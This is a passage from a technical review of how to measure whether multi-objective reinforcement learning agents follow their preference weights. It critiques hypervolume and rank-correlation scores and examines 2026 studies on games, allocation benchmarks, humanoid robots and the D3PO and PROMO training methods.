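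How the tester fills in the other weights also matters. The published algorithm draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of producing random numbers that sum to one, but it can be read in two ways. If the tester draws their ratios once per sweep and then keeps them, an optimal policy with linear weights never loses speed as the speed weight rises, and it scores 1. If the tester draws new ratios at every step, an optimal policy can lose points for the same reason that lowered ρ in the example with P and Q. (Jiang and colleagues train their own agents with the smooth Tchebycheff rule, so the guarantee for linear weights doesn't automatically apply to them.)

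Jiang and colleagues checked whether the choice of Dirichlet distribution matters. On two problems with five objectives, they varied the parameter that determines whether the random weights cluster near equality or near the corners. Scores fluctuated from one trained policy to another, but their average stayed fairly stable. They also acknowledge that the ordering score does not measure the size of the changes. They value the score's robustness to outliers and see it as a supplement to hypervolume, which depends on size. However, hypervolume cannot fill this gap, because the unresponsive courier has an excellent hypervolume as well.

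### The proportion of non-dominated solutions

The same benchmark includes a check on how reliable individual outcomes are. The tester runs the policy once at each point of an evenly spaced grid of weights and computes

PNDS = (number of outcomes that no other outcome dominates) / (number of outcomes).

This proportion was only 3 per cent for the courier that got stuck at most settings. Jiang and colleagues point out that calculating it doesn't require knowing the true Pareto front. It also doesn't require a second algorithm, unlike an older score called purity, which compares each outcome with the pooled results of several methods. They add that a high proportion with a low hypervolume can indicate that the agent is trapped in a local optimum. The badly trained courier would fit this description, since none of its three outcomes dominates another.

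All five couriers in the table score 100 per cent, so the proportion does not measure controllability. It is useful alongside an ordering measure because a policy can respond in the right order and still fail at random.

Scores on this measure are hard to compare across problems with different numbers of objectives. As the number of objectives grows, one outcome is less likely to dominate another, so a poor policy can score higher simply because the problem has more objectives. If the returns on each objective were independent random numbers, one of two outcomes would dominate the other half the time with two objectives, but only one time in 16 with five. The grid of weights also grows quickly. In steps of 0.1, it has 11 points for two objectives and 1,001 for five.

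Chance variation can also greatly lower a good policy's score. The optimal courier produces outcome A at 45 of 101 settings. Exact copies don't dominate each other, so without randomness all 45 count as non-dominated. But if each measured return includes a small independent error, a copy that is slightly higher on both objectives by chance dominates many of the others. On average, only about 4 of the 45 copies remain non-dominated, and the optimal courier's proportion drops from 100 to about 12 per cent. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by running every policy without randomness in its actions, but a tester working with a physical robot can't remove randomness from the robot's surroundings.

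### Separating faults from optimal responses

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. One is to report every objective separately, as De las Heras Molins and colleagues already do. The other suggestions below are inferences from the examples above and from the behaviour of optimal policies, and still need testing on trained agents.

When raising one weight, the tester should keep the ratios among the others fixed. In a task with speed, battery and punctuality, the tester could hold the battery and punctuality weights at 1 to 6 while raising the speed weight from 0 to 1, then repeat the sweep at 1 to 1 and 6 to 1. With linear weights, an optimal policy's speed return cannot fall during such a sweep. A fall larger than chance would explain is therefore a fault, though it might not be if the weights were scattered over the simplex. Comparing the returns with their sorted copy, as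 Jiang and colleagues do, avoids penalizing plateaus. But it also gives a constant sequence a score of 1, which should be reported as "no response" instead.

Scattered weights are still useful for checking the law of supply, (w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0, on pairs of settings. The policy that chose optimally between P and Q would pass for every pair, despite its ρ of 0.32 on speed. If the product is negative for a pair, the scalarised returns at the two settings fall short of the best attainable by a combined amount at least equal to its magnitude. However, a policy that ignores its weights also passes.

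To find weak responses, the tester needs to measure how much the return changes. The simplest measure is the return at the highest weight in a sweep minus the return at the lowest, divided by the difference that good policies achieve between the same two settings. A negative value means that the response is reversed. De las Heras Molins and colleagues plot each return against its weight, with a band that shows how much the returns of policies without weight inputs vary. The band helps show whether a change is real, because a curve that stays inside it is no evidence that the weights control the return, however high its rank correlation.

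Detecting poor quality requires a reference optimum. For each of a few weight settings, the tester trains an ordinary policy on those weights alone and compares its scalarised return with that of the weight-conditioned policy. The difference estimates how much utility the user loses. The table shows the result for couriers that could all have produced A, B and C. The response is the change in speed return between speed weights of 0.1 and 0.9, divided by the optimal courier's change, which is 9.

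| Courier | Response on speed | Average shortfall in scalarised return |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 100% | 0 |
| Reversed | −100% | 4.80 |
| Always steady, (6, 6) | 0% | 2.07 |
| Faint | 0.4% | 2.06 |
| Badly trained | 44% | 4.00 |

The faint courier now looks almost the same as the one that ignores its weights, as it should. The badly trained courier responds in the right direction but has a larger shortfall than either. A tester needs both columns and would also want the returns at intermediate settings, because a policy can behave well at both ends of a sweep and badly in between.

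Using separately trained policies as a reference also helps explain plateaus. If they level off at the same weight as the weight-conditioned policy, the environment is the likely cause. If they keep improving past that weight, the weight-conditioned policy is probably the cause.

The main drawback is the extra training. Every reference setting needs its own run, and weight-conditioned policies are built to avoid separate runs. It may be practical to train references for a few settings, including one for each objective with all the weight on it. PD-MORL already trains agents for these single-objective settings, but they can be poor references, as they were for the simulated hopping robot. A weak reference makes the shortfall too small and can make the response look stronger than it is, so the tester should replace a reference whenever any other policy achieves a higher scalarised return at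 the same weights.

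## Experiments in which good scores hid a weak response

The couriers were invented, but two studies from 2026 found that some trained agents behave like them. In both studies, agents with a high hypervolume responded weakly to their weights or could not respond at all.

### Three games

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues reported tests on three computer games. In Tetris, the agent earns rewards for dropping pieces quickly, for rotating them and for clearing several lines at once. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid. Each earns rewards for eating food and the corpses of other snakes, and gets a penalty for hitting a wall or another snake. The third game is a simplified team battle in the style of Dota 2, in which five agents earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying enemy towers, and get a penalty for dying. The software, PufferMO, extends a fast reinforcement learning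 library called PufferLib, and one training run takes 3 to 17 minutes.

The study compares MOPPO, which receives the weights as an input, with a version of MOPPO without that input and with ordinary PPO, which trains on a single reward. Only the agent that receives the weights can respond when they change.

For each agent and game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 runs with different random seeds. They kept the best run, judged by success in the game and return at equal weights. They then tested MOPPO at 30 weight vectors spread evenly over the simplex.

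| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle game | PPO | 1.3302 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.3447 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO | 0.3651 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.1680 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.3098 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO | 1.0214 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
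| Tetris | PPO | 0.1268 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO without weights | 0.1181 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO | 0.4284 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

PPO has the highest hypervolume in two of the three games, and in the battle game it falls only 0.0008 short of the maximum, 1.331. Returns on each objective are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the reference point is at −0.1, so a single outcome that was best on all three objectives would fill a cube with sides of 1.1 and reach that maximum (1.1³ = 1.331).

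We can use this number to work out how good PPO's outcomes were. If every outcome missed the best value on at least one objective by more than a distance e, a cube with sides of e would be empty in the top corner. That means e³ can be at most 0.0008, so e can be at most about 0.09. At least one PPO outcome was therefore within 10 per cent of the range from the best observed value on all three objectives at once.

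PPO's high hypervolume was therefore justified, because PPO served almost every possible user of the battle game better than MOPPO did. The three objectives also seem to conflict very little, perhaps because a team that stays alive gains more experience and destroys more towers. If one way of playing is close to the best for everybody, even an optimal agent would gain little by changing its play when the weights change. The battle game clearly shows that a high hypervolume is not evidence that an agent responds to the weights, but it is a poor test of how well an agent can be steered.

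PPO also differs from MOPPO in more than the weight input. In the battle game, only the multi-objective version has a penalty for dying, so PPO apparently trained without it. Comparing MOPPO with and without weights is cleaner, and the usual scores are much more informative there. MOPPO with weights has higher hypervolume, expected utility and cosine similarity in all three games, although its hypervolume is only 6 per cent higher in the battle game, compared with more than three times as high in Snake and Tetris.

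The conclusion that these scores don't consistently identify the one controllable agent therefore depends on having PPO in the table. It is still a fair warning, because most papers compare different algorithms, not two versions of the same one. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also say that conditioning on the weights "trades peak performance for solution diversity", but their results don't support this. The version without the weight input does even worse against PPO in the battle game and in Snake, so the loss must come from something else in how MOPPO trains.

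Sparsity is the only score that separates MOPPO from both other agents in every game. MOPPO scores worst on it because its outcomes are the most spread out.

### Which objectives responded

For more detail, the table lists the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between each objective's weight and its return, next to the size of the reward in the game.

| Game | Objective | Reward | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
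| Tetris | Clearing several lines | up to 1 | 0.874 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.733 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.01 | 0.695 |
| Battle game | Destroying a tower | 4.53 | 0.056 |
| | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.520 |
| | Gaining experience | 0.00169 | 0.737 |
| Snake | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.959 |
| | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.160 |
| | Eating corpses | 0.01 | −0.655 |

In Tetris, all three returns rise with their weights. Two of the rewards are for pressing a button, so the agent can collect more of them immediately, which may make them unusually easy to control. Even here, MOPPO's expected utility is only 2 per cent higher than that of the version without weights.

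Unequal reward sizes don't explain the pattern of weak responses elsewhere. In Tetris and Snake, objectives with larger rewards have higher correlations, but in the battle game the order is exactly reversed. Destroying towers earns by far the most reward in that game, yet it shows no detectable response to changes in its weight, which is what we would expect if destroying towers is the best plan at nearly every weight setting.

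The estimates are also rough, because they come from only 30 settings. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the tower correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.4, so we can't tell from this test whether there was no response or a moderate one.

The most worrying result is for corpses, because the snakes ate fewer as the weight on eating them went up. De las Heras Molins and colleagues say that this hints at a problem in the reward design, and they list the training process and the structure of the environment as other possible causes of weak or negative correlations. Changes in the other weights can't account for the result alone. They can lower the correlation even for an optimal policy, but they should not make it negative when the weights are spread evenly across the simplex, and chance would produce a correlation as far from zero as −0.655 only about once in 10,000 tests.

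At least two explanations remain, and neither has direct evidence yet. One is weak training. A corpse is worth a hundredth of the penalty for dying, and a snake with most of its weight on corpses has little reason to stay alive long enough to find any. The other is that the Snake environment changes with the weights. All 256 snakes receive the same weights in a test, so raising the weight on corpses also changes the number of corpses and the competition for them. The guarantee for optimal policies doesn't cover this. A tester could separate the two explanations by changing one snake's weights while the other 255 keep theirs.

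De las Heras Molins and colleagues searched for good MOPPO training settings only for Tetris, and used the library's defaults for the other two games. They also trained the Tetris agent for 3 billion steps, compared with 500 million in Snake and 150 million in the battle game. More tuning and longer training might have produced a better response in those two games too.

### Changing the weights in the middle of a game

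De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights during a single game of Tetris. For the first 500 steps, the weights were 0.5 on dropping pieces quickly, 0.5 on clearing several lines and 0 on rotation. For the next 500 steps, all the weight was on rotation, and the agent began to rotate pieces much more often without further training.

The rewards took a short while to respond to the new weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues attribute the delay to the network's LSTM, a memory layer that carries information over from earlier steps. This is plausible, especially since an agent that normally keeps one set of weights for a whole episode is not trained on changes within an episode. They could test this explanation by clearing the memory at step 500 and seeing whether the delay disappears.

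The demonstration covers one game and the largest possible change to the rotation weight. It is good evidence that the agent uses its weights during play, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond if the rotation weight moved from 0.3 to 0.4.

### How far the correlations can be trusted

All nine correlations come from runs that were selected without regard to controllability, so we don't know how much the correlations vary from one training run to another. Corpse-eating might be reversed in all 30 runs of Snake or only in the one that played best. Testing every run would have been quick, as each takes less than 20 minutes to train.

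One of the significance marks also looks wrong. The correlation of 0.520 for avoiding death in the battle game is marked p < .001, but with 30 pairs of weight and return, the two-sided p-value is about .003. It would take at least 37 pairs to get below .001. Either the calculation used more data than the 30 weight vectors the study describes, or the mark is a mistake. The other six marked correlations are below .001 with 30 pairs. Any error here matters little for the conclusion, since .003 is still fairly strong evidence that this agent responds.

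The experiment also lacks a partly controllable agent, which is a bigger gap. Both comparison agents ignore the weights completely, so the experiment can't show whether rank correlation distinguishes a weak response from a strong one. A tester could easily build a partly controllable agent by replacing the requested weights with random ones in half of the episodes. This would halve the average response, but the order of the average returns would stay the same, and with enough episodes so would ρ. Rank correlation would therefore probably fail to detect the weaker response, as it did with the faint courier.

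### A benchmark of allocation problems

Jiang and colleagues released GraphAllocBench in January 2026. Its problems are set in a simulated city with resources, such as water, food and labour, and demands, such as a food bank. At each step, the agent adds or removes one unit of production for one demand, or does nothing. Adding a unit uses up the resources it needs, and removing one returns them. The objectives are functions of the final production levels. In the easiest problem, each of two objectives rises smoothly with the production of its own product. In harder ones, the objectives oscillate, jump, or stay at zero until production passes a threshold.

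Jiang and colleagues compared four algorithms on the 16 smaller problems, with five training runs each. One is their own weight-conditioned PPO, which trains on the smooth Tchebycheff rule. The others are PD-MORL, envelope Q-learning and Pareto set learning, the hypernetwork method. Each cell below gives the hypervolume as a share of the ideal, then the proportion of non-dominated outcomes, then the ordering score.

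| Problem | PPO | PD-MORL | Envelope Q-learning | Pareto set learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5c | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.52 / 0.75 | 0.41 / 0.13 / 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.27 / 0.65 |
| 3a | 0.81 / 0.38 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 0.22 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.16 / 0.81 |
| 3b | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.83 | 0.01 / 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.20 / 0.09 / 0.61 |
| 4a | 0.84 / 0.30 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.07 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.22 / 0.98 |

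Problem 5c is the best example of a weak response that hypervolume does not reveal. Pareto set learning has the highest hypervolume, but its lead over PPO is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied. Hypervolume alone therefore gives no reason to prefer PPO, but PPO's ordering score is 0.92, compared with 0.65 for Pareto set learning. These scores correspond to average correlations of about 0.8 and 0.3.

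Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about problems 3a, 3b and 4a, saying that the "high-coverage sets" of Pareto set learning contain few non-dominated outcomes, but these examples are weaker. On 3a and 3b, PPO has the higher hypervolume, so Pareto set learning has no high score for the other measures to correct. On 4a, Pareto set learning has the best ordering score as well as the best hypervolume. Its low proportion of non-dominated outcomes is a sign of unreliable quality rather than a weak response.

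On eight of the 16 problems, the algorithm with the highest hypervolume also has the highest ordering score or ties for it. With four algorithms, we would expect four such matches by chance, so the two scores are related, but neither can replace the other. The clearest reversal is on problem 1b, which has oscillating objectives. Pareto set learning has a higher hypervolume than PPO (0.89 versus 0.70) but a lower ordering score (0.88 versus 0.98), and both gaps are about three standard errors. Jiang and colleagues advise reading such comparisons as trends, because there are only five runs and results on the hardest problems vary a lot.

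A high ordering score can also accompany very poor outcomes. On problem 3b, PD-MORL has the best ordering score of the four but about 1 per cent of the ideal hypervolume. This may be partly because a constant sequence of returns scores 1. Rewards in problem 3b are sparse, and an agent that earned nothing on an objective, whatever the weights, would score 1 on that objective.

### Better coverage, worse order

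The most striking results come from the three largest problems, which have 100 resources, 100 demands and five objectives. For these, Jiang and colleagues kept PPO and changed only the part of the network that processes the state of the city. One version is a standard network that takes the whole allocation as a list of numbers. The other two are graph networks, which use the links between resources and demands. One summarises the graph with fixed averages and maxima, and the other uses attention, which learns how much each part should count given the objective weights.

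| Problem | Standard network | Graph network, fixed summary | Graph network, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 million / 0.86 | 9.3 million / 0.72 | 14.2 million / 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 million / 0.87 | 7.9 million / 0.74 | 14.6 million / 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 million / 0.82 | 25.2 million / 0.63 | 33.7 million / 0.54 |

The first number in each cell is the hypervolume and the second is the ordering score. On all three problems, hypervolume rises from left to right and the ordering score falls. On 6c, hypervolume more than quadruples while the ordering score drops from 0.82 to 0.54, equivalent to the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.08. By this measure, the agent with the highest hypervolume barely responds to changes in the objective weights, even though its attention layer receives them directly.

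Hypervolume with five objectives grows with the fifth power of the returns, so returns 34 per cent higher on every objective would be enough to produce the increase on 6c. That is a real improvement, but much smaller than "four times better" suggests.

The standard network's high ordering score might also come partly from returns that don't change with the weights. Its outcomes can't be the same at every setting, because its non-dominated proportion would then be 100 per cent, and it is between 13 and 20 per cent. But the return on a single objective could still be constant within many sweeps, and each of those sweeps would count as perfect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the standard network finds solutions that match the weights better but are further from the best attainable. To confirm this, they would need to report how many sweeps were constant and how far the returns moved in the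 others.

It is also unclear what ordering score an optimal agent would get on these problems. On the smaller ones, Jiang and colleagues find the ideal hypervolume by listing all possible allocations, and an ideal ordering score could be computed from the same list. The number of objectives is probably not the main difficulty, because their agent still had an ordering score of 0.89 with 20 objectives in a separate test that used simple objectives that always rise with production.

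### Related results and the lack of a replication

Together, the two studies show that hypervolume and the order of the returns can rank the same agents differently, in games and allocation problems, and under linear and Tchebycheff rules. It is still unclear from these studies how often users lose much as a result. Neither study compares its agents with policies trained separately for each setting, so we can't tell how much of each weak response was a fault in the agent.

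As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated either set of experiments. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) reports a related result. It tested a training shortcut on 36 combinations of algorithm and control task, and the shortcut made 19 of them perform worse. The damage correlated only loosely with the number of distinct trade-offs an agent offered (0.40). It correlated more closely with the share of weight settings at which utility fell below 90 per cent of the baseline (−0.73), although partly because both quantities are calculated from the same returns. In one case, the agents kept their variety of outcomes but lost value at every weight setting. Variety is therefore a poor substitute for utility, but these measures use the best outcome available for each setting and don't test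 whether the agent produces that outcome when given those weights.

In the closest thing to a follow-up, an October 2026 study, Huang and colleagues adapted the rank measures to simulated humanoid robots. The robots have five style objectives: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The test raises one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 while the others keep their ratios, and measures the percentage of pairs of settings whose returns are in the right order. A policy whose returns varied at random would score about 50 per cent.

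Huang and colleagues compared four versions of PPO, with three training runs each, and did not find the reversal that Jiang and colleagues did. In the first of two software frameworks, the version with the highest hypervolume (0.316, against about 0.11 for the rest) also put the most pairs in the right order, 85 per cent, but changing one weight disturbed the other objectives more than in any other version. In the second framework, the same version had the lowest hypervolume of the three tested, and all three put 92 to 94 per cent of pairs in the right order.

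The response was again uneven across objectives. One version in the first framework had 81 per cent of pairs in the right order on average, but 98 per cent for foot clearance and only 53 per cent for smoothness. Its smoothness return changed by less than 1 per cent of the possible range over the whole sweep. Its energy return was also nearly flat, though that may be harmless. All four versions reached about the same energy return once the energy weight was 0.4, so this one may have had little energy left to save.

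The evidence that Huang and colleagues' robots respond to their weights comes from the sweeps, not from hypervolume. They use hypervolume to argue that all four versions respond, because a policy that ignored the weights and returned 0.5 on every objective would have a hypervolume of only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and all their agents exceed that. But a policy that ignored the weights and returned 0.8 on every objective would have a hypervolume of 0.33, which is higher than any of their agents achieved.

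## Training changes meant to strengthen the response

Some researchers have changed the training to make weight-conditioned policies respond more strongly to changes in the weights. They clip each objective's update separately, penalise a policy for acting alike under different weights, or adjust conflicting gradients before updating the network. These changes often improve the trade-offs a policy can achieve, but few of the experiments tested whether the policy makes the trade-off its user asks for.

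### The diagnosis behind D3PO

Ambadkar and colleagues present D3PO, a multi-objective variant of PPO, in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that earlier methods found poor trade-offs because conflicting objectives cancel each other out during training and because the policy comes to act the same way whatever the weights on its objectives are.

Conflict is measured using each objective's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would raise that objective fastest. Two gradients conflict if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. This happened in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps according to one passage of the paper, and 30 to 55 per cent according to another. It became more common as training went on.

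Ambadkar and colleagues also measure how much the weighted advantages cancel out when PPO adds them. The courier's fast step has an advantage vector of (0.4, −0.5), so at equal weights the two parts are 0.2 and −0.25. Their magnitudes total 0.45, but they sum to −0.05, so 89 per cent cancels out. Ambadkar and colleagues report the loss in their experiments as 60 to 65 per cent in one place and 50 to 65 per cent in another.

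Both measurements are consistent with successful training. At equal weights, the speed gained by the fast step is worth almost as much as the battery charge it uses, so the push should be small. When a policy is optimal for its weights, no small change to its parameters can raise the scalarised return, so the weighted gradients must cancel. With two objectives, this means they point in exactly opposite directions. Successful training would therefore increase the conflict between the gradients as the policy approaches the Pareto front.

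### Clipping before or after weighting

The stronger part of the argument concerns clipping, the rule by which PPO stops pushing an action's probability once it has moved too far. Let ρ be the action's current probability divided by its probability when the program collected the data. MOPPO adds up the weighted advantages and then clips the total. D3PO clips each objective separately,

Lᵢ = E[min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)],

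where Aᵢ is the advantage on objective i, and "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. It then maximises the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ. Ambadkar and colleagues call this late-stage weighting, and they set ε to 0.2.

They prove that the two orders give the same gradient as long as ρ stays within the range. Immediately after data collection, ρ is 1 for every action, so the orders can differ only after repeated passes over the same data have shifted the probabilities, and only when the objectives disagree about the action.

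The table shows the push on the courier's fast step. A positive number makes the step more likely.

| ρ | Weights (0.6, 0.4), weight first | Weights (0.6, 0.4), clip first | Weights (0.5, 0.5), weight first | Weights (0.5, 0.5), clip first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.04 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 1.0 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

At weights of (0.6, 0.4), the weighted advantage is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so the fast step is slightly better than the critic's estimate. Say the step's probability has already risen by 30 per cent, which exceeds PPO's upper limit. With weighting first, the total advantage is positive, so PPO stops raising the probability. With clipping first, only the speed part stops contributing. The battery part still counts in full, so the update makes the step less likely.

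Ambadkar and colleagues give a similar example, with advantages of +1 and −0.9 at equal weights, and say that weighting before clipping destroys a valid learning signal. The lost signal does not seem valuable, because the action is slightly good under the user's own weights and clipping first pushes the policy away from it.

 

In every row outside the range, clipping before weighting pushes the probability back towards its old value, whichever direction the weights favour, so it restricts change more. Because the formula takes a minimum, the separately clipped objective is also never larger than the jointly clipped one. At ρ = 1.3 and weights of (0.6, 0.4), for example, the values are 0.028 when clipped separately and 0.048 when clipped jointly. D3PO may therefore do better because it restricts updates more, rather than because it preserves information about each objective. Running the ordinary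 order, with weighting before clipping, and a tighter limit on each update would help to separate the two explanations.

Ambadkar and colleagues have experimental evidence for the order they use. They trained three simulated robots with five random seeds each and compared weighting the advantages first, clipping them first, and an intermediate version that puts them on a common scale before weighting and clipping. Each table cell gives the hypervolume, in hundreds of thousands, followed by the expected utility.

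| Robot | Weight first | Rescale, weight, clip | Clip first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 / 287 | 2.67 / 401 | 3.76 / 511 |
| Hopper | 1.23 / 238 | 1.25 / 245 | 1.30 / 247 |
| Ant | 1.53 / 271 | 1.60 / 275 | 1.91 / 314 |

Clipping first has the best averages on all three robots. Ambadkar and colleagues add that moving from the middle version to clipping first brings a much larger gain than rescaling does, particularly on the humanoid. Their figures support this for the ant but not for the humanoid, where rescaling adds 1.17 to the hypervolume and changing the order adds 1.09.

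Their descriptions of the middle version are also inconsistent. In one, the program rescales each advantage before weighting it, but in a later proof the weights come first. In that order, rescaling would cancel any weight that the whole batch shares, because it divides by the standard deviation. If the experiment applied the weights first, the policy would have learned less about its weights for a reason unrelated to clipping.

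Mousa and colleagues chose the opposite order for PROMO, their controller for a four-legged robot, and clip only after weighting and summing the advantages. They point out that the order matters because PPO decides whether to clip based on the combined advantage. Their sum also includes a fixed reward for walking properly, which has no user weight and which the critic doesn't predict separately. They didn't compare the two orders experimentally, so D3PO has the better evidence on hypervolume and expected utility. Neither group has tested which order makes returns follow the weights more closely.

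### A penalty for acting alike

D3PO's other change is a diversity penalty. For each weight vector w, the program creates a neighbour w′ by adding a little random noise, and compares how the policy would act under each. The penalty is the average over states of

(KL(π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. The term ‖w − w′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The penalty is therefore lowest when the difference in behaviour is α times the difference in weights. Training minimises

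−Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + λ × penalty,

with α = 1 and λ = 0.01 in the main experiments.

Suppose the courier's only action is a throttle setting, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. At equal weights, the average setting is 0.60. Moving the weights to (0.6, 0.4) changes them by 0.2 in total, so the penalty is zero if the divergence is also 0.2. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is the squared difference in averages divided by twice the variance, so the average throttle has to move by 0.063. The penalty is zero whether the average rises to 0.663 or falls to 0.537, even though the user has asked for more speed.

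Only the returns train the policy to respond in the right direction, and they do so weakly when ignoring the weights barely reduces the return, as for the courier with large speed returns. The penalty also doesn't start a response where there is none. When two distributions are identical, a tiny change to either leaves their divergence at zero to a first approximation, so the gradient of the penalty is zero too. Once the distributions differ slightly, the penalty enlarges the difference, whatever its direction. It therefore strengthens the response of a courier that slows down slightly when asked for speed, just as it does for one that speeds up.

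Different actions don't always lead to different returns. A courier could satisfy the diversity penalty by weaving slightly from side to side at some weights and not others, while losing almost no speed or battery. This may have happened in the experiments with D3PO. When Ambadkar and colleagues applied the weights first but kept the penalty, the humanoid still ended up with a single non-dominated outcome.

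The penalty also applies where an optimal policy shouldn't change. The original courier's best behaviour is the same at every speed weight from 0.6 to 0.95, yet a policy that acts the same across that range is penalised. Ambadkar and colleagues reply that the returns will outweigh the penalty where an environment offers only a few good behaviours. Whether they do depends on λ, although on the humanoid the team got almost the same hypervolume with λ anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

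The target fits a steady response poorly, because divergence grows with the square of the shift in throttle, while the target grows in proportion to the change in weights. If the courier's throttle rises steadily with the weight change, doubling that change from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the divergence from 0.2 to 0.8, when the target is 0.4. A steady response can match the target at only one size of weight change, so the amount of noise used to create w′ affects how strong a response the penalty favours.

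Despite these problems, the penalty clearly improved the humanoid's scores. Removing it lowered hypervolume from 3.76 to 2.32 and expected utility from 511 to 383, and left only one non-dominated outcome. Hypervolume stayed fairly high across a wide range of targets, at 3.71 with α = 0.1 and 3.20 with α = 10, but was only 2.50 at the extreme of α = 0, which penalises any difference at all.

### What D3PO's benchmark results measure

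Ambadkar and colleagues compared D3PO with five other methods on six continuous control tasks, using five seeds and 5 million steps of experience per run. The table shows D3PO's lead over the best of the other methods on each score.

| Task | Objectives | Lead in hypervolume | Lead in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 13% | 6% |
| Hopper | 3 | 29% | 9% |
| Ant | 2 | 146% | 84% |
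| Ant | 3 | 238% | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 94% | 51% |
| Building heating | 9 | 22% | 2% |

D3PO also led on two tasks with discrete actions. These are strong results for a single network, and the equal budget makes the comparison fairer. Ambadkar and colleagues say that two of the rivals' original papers did not count the experience gathered by six to eight parallel processes. With longer training, the rivals might still catch up. On the building task, returns about 2 per cent higher on each of the nine objectives would raise hypervolume by 22 per cent.

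None of the three reported scores directly measures controllability. Expected utility comes closest. Ambadkar and colleagues calculate it from the returns at each requested setting, but they don't report its skill and response terms separately.

We can check whether a policy that ignores its weights could produce their figures. If it always returned (v₁, v₂), and the two objectives had equal test weights on average, its expected utility U would be (v₁ + v₂)/2. The reference point for the two-objective robots is (−100, −100), so the policy's hypervolume would be (v₁ + 100)(v₂ + 100), which is at most (U + 100)².

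| Robot, two objectives | Expected utility | Most a constant outcome could score | D3PO's hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 248 | 121,000 | 135,000 |
| Ant | 398 | 248,000 | 288,000 |
| Humanoid | 556 | 430,000 | 403,000 |

The hopper and ant policies must have produced different outcomes at different weights, though this doesn't show that the outcomes followed the weights. The humanoid's two scores, however, are exactly what a policy would get if it returned about (721, 391) at every weight setting.

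Ambadkar and colleagues present the humanoid as their most direct evidence that D3PO does not ignore the weights. Several rivals have a sparsity of 0, which they interpret as a collapse to one policy, while D3PO has a sparsity of 0.003 (in units of 10,000). But their table gives the rivals' values to only two decimal places, and D3PO's value would also round to 0.00. Their plot of the humanoid's outcomes is better evidence, since it shows D3PO reaching a range of trade-offs. To show that the weights control the policy, they would need to report which weights led to each trade-off. Those measurements should be easy to collect, because they have already built a demonstration in which a user moves sliders while a simulated robot is running.

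### Stronger penalties and weaker control

Mousa and colleagues did measure controllability while varying a diversity penalty. Theirs has no target. It adds

−λ × E[‖w − w′‖ × D(π(·|s, w), π(·|s, w′))]

to the quantity that training minimises, where D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Larger differences in behaviour always lower this term, especially between distant weights, so nothing in it stops the differences from growing. It shares two features with D3PO's penalty: it is indifferent to the direction of the response, and it has no gradient when the policy acts identically at both settings.

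They trained the controller with five values of λ and without the penalty, and averaged the evaluation results over three seeds. Controllability here is the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, averaged over three objectives.

| λ | Controllability | Hypervolume | Share of runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
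| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

The strongest penalty produced the highest hypervolume and by far the lowest controllability. This is probably because the robot's behaviour varied more, which spread its outcomes over a larger area, but no longer followed the weights. Average training reward fell only from 26.8 without the penalty to 26.5, so an engineer watching only reward and hypervolume would probably have chosen the strongest penalty.

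Ranking the table's six settings by controllability gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by hypervolume, with a rank correlation of −0.94. Six settings are few, however, and the pattern doesn't hold for an alternative penalty that Mousa and colleagues applied to the network's internal representation instead of its actions. For that penalty, the correlation over five settings is about −0.1.

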